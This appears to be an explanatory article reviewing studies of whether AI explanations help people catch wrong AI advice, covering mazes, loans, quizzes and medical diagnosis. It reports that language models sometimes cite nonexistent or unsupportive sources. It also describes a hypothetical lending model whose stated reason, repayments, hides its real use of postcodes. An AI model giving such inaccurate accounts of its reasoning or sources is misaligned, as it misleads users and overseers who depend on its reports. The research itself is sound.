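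To test their theory, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because a route can be very hard to find, but anybody can follow a suggested one and see whether it runs into a wall. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong advice in hard mazes but made no difference in easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand.

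People also accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, they valued explanations more when the mazes were harder, and also when the explanations were simpler. This is good evidence that overreliance isn't a fixed habit, although a maze is an unusually favourable case because everything needed to check the answer is on the page.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose its explanations by asking officers which they preferred could easily pick the wrong ones.

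Even a useful explanation won't help people notice mistakes if they have a reason to avoid it or don't realise it would help. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could use an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants overruled it more often. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, explanations added to what participants already knew and improved their decisions, yet participants still undervalued them.

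### Sources and contradictions

Questions of fact are harder to check than mazes, but links to sources can help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources and took contradictions in the replies as a warning. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people saw answers from an invented model called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were right, included an explanation, and included links to sources.

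Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also made people rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources have to be real and relevant to work, and Kim and colleagues point out that language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support what they write.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves, for example by giving two figures that couldn't both be correct. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was none. The contradictions arose naturally in the models' replies and were not added at random, so these explanations may have been worse in other ways too. But the finding fits the one about deceptive headlines, where faulty logic also made readers more wary. If developers train a model to write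 more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate, they remove one of the few warnings that readers can use.

A quiz tournament gives more evidence that explanations help when they point readers to something they can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. In one part of each game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players abandoned their own wrong answers 12 per cent more often.

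These players failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent of opportunities, and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one less often, in 1.7 per cent. They sometimes judged explanations by the wrong features, trusting those that contained quotations or resembled the question on the surface, when coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. A quotation makes an explanation easy to check, but it can also make a weak explanation look well supported.

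### Readers who know enough to check

Some people can easily check an explanation that others cannot check at all. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, members of the public and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with help from an AI. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a language model's written explanation (DHInsights, 2026). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that the fluent explanations caused the largest fall in the public's accuracy when the AI was wrong, about 21 per cent. The doctors' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, which suggests that the harm Khanna and colleagues found among students might be smaller in practising doctors.

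Experience doesn't always protect people, though. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students analysed 80 images each, and written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much. Combining the text with a saliency map worked better than either alone. The effect also depended on whether the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Error-filled explanations of correct answers did harm because they gave people a reason to reject good advice.

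The best recent result in favour of explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without any AI. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

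Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct a model's errors, but other figures in the paper make this doubtful. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were no better at rejecting it. They followed it in 30.4 per cent of cases, compared with 25.0 to 30.6 per cent for those who saw a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when asked to reason step by step, in 80 per cent of cases rather than 75 per cent, which could account for several points of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the differences in advice, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong.

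A third group of radiologists saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. They followed a wrong first suggestion in 63.3 to 80.0 per cent of cases, even though doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early.

### Checking the answer without understanding the model

When explanations helped, people could compare something in them with something they could see or already knew, such as the walls of a maze, a source or a clue in a quiz question. The explanations didn't have to describe how the model had reached its answer. Those that Kim and colleagues studied were justifications, and a justification that people can check may be enough to help them catch a mistake.

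An unfaithful explanation can still help someone catch a wrong decision. The second applicant's letter gave his repayments as the reason for the refusal, although the model had used his postcode. A loan officer can divide the repayments by his income, see that they are too high, and rightly uphold the refusal. If the model then refuses his neighbour a small loan and the letter gives the same reason, the same calculation shows that the reason is false, and the officer catches the error. But she still doesn't know that the model uses postcodes, so she can't predict which applicant it will wrongly refuse next.

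A faithful explanation may give the officer little to check. She can confirm that the late payments and the steady job in the first applicant's SHAP explanation are in the file, but she can't tell from the scores whether the late payments should outweigh the job. She also can't check the conclusion, because nobody will know for years whether the applicant would have repaid. Predictions about people are much harder to check than mazes, sums or historical facts.

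Faithfulness matters when the mistake lies in what the model relies on. The students who saw that a classifier was using snow to recognise wolves could compare this with what they knew about wolves. They would have learned nothing from a sensible-sounding explanation that described the animal's ears and muzzle. Even with a faithful explanation, people have to see why the evidence is irrelevant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which biased models seriously reduced clinicians' accuracy. The explanations showed that the models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this didn't help the clinicians recover their accuracy.

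It is even harder to check what an explanation leaves out. In a study reported by ScienceBlog, people who saw explanations based on task-relevant factors often assumed that the AI had no gender bias, and became less likely to overrule it. Explanations that pointed to gender led people to overrule different recommendations, but neither kind made their decisions more accurate than no explanation did. A loan officer who reads a sensible reason about repayments could likewise assume that the AI has no postcode bias.

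A bank can test whether its explanations help by having loan officers review old applications from people who received loans, since it knows who repaid. It should include many applications the model got wrong, show explanations to only half of the officers, and count how often officers follow the model's right and wrong advice separately. If officers who see explanations follow the model more often but catch fewer of its mistakes, the explanations are making them more compliant, even if all of them say the explanations are helpful.
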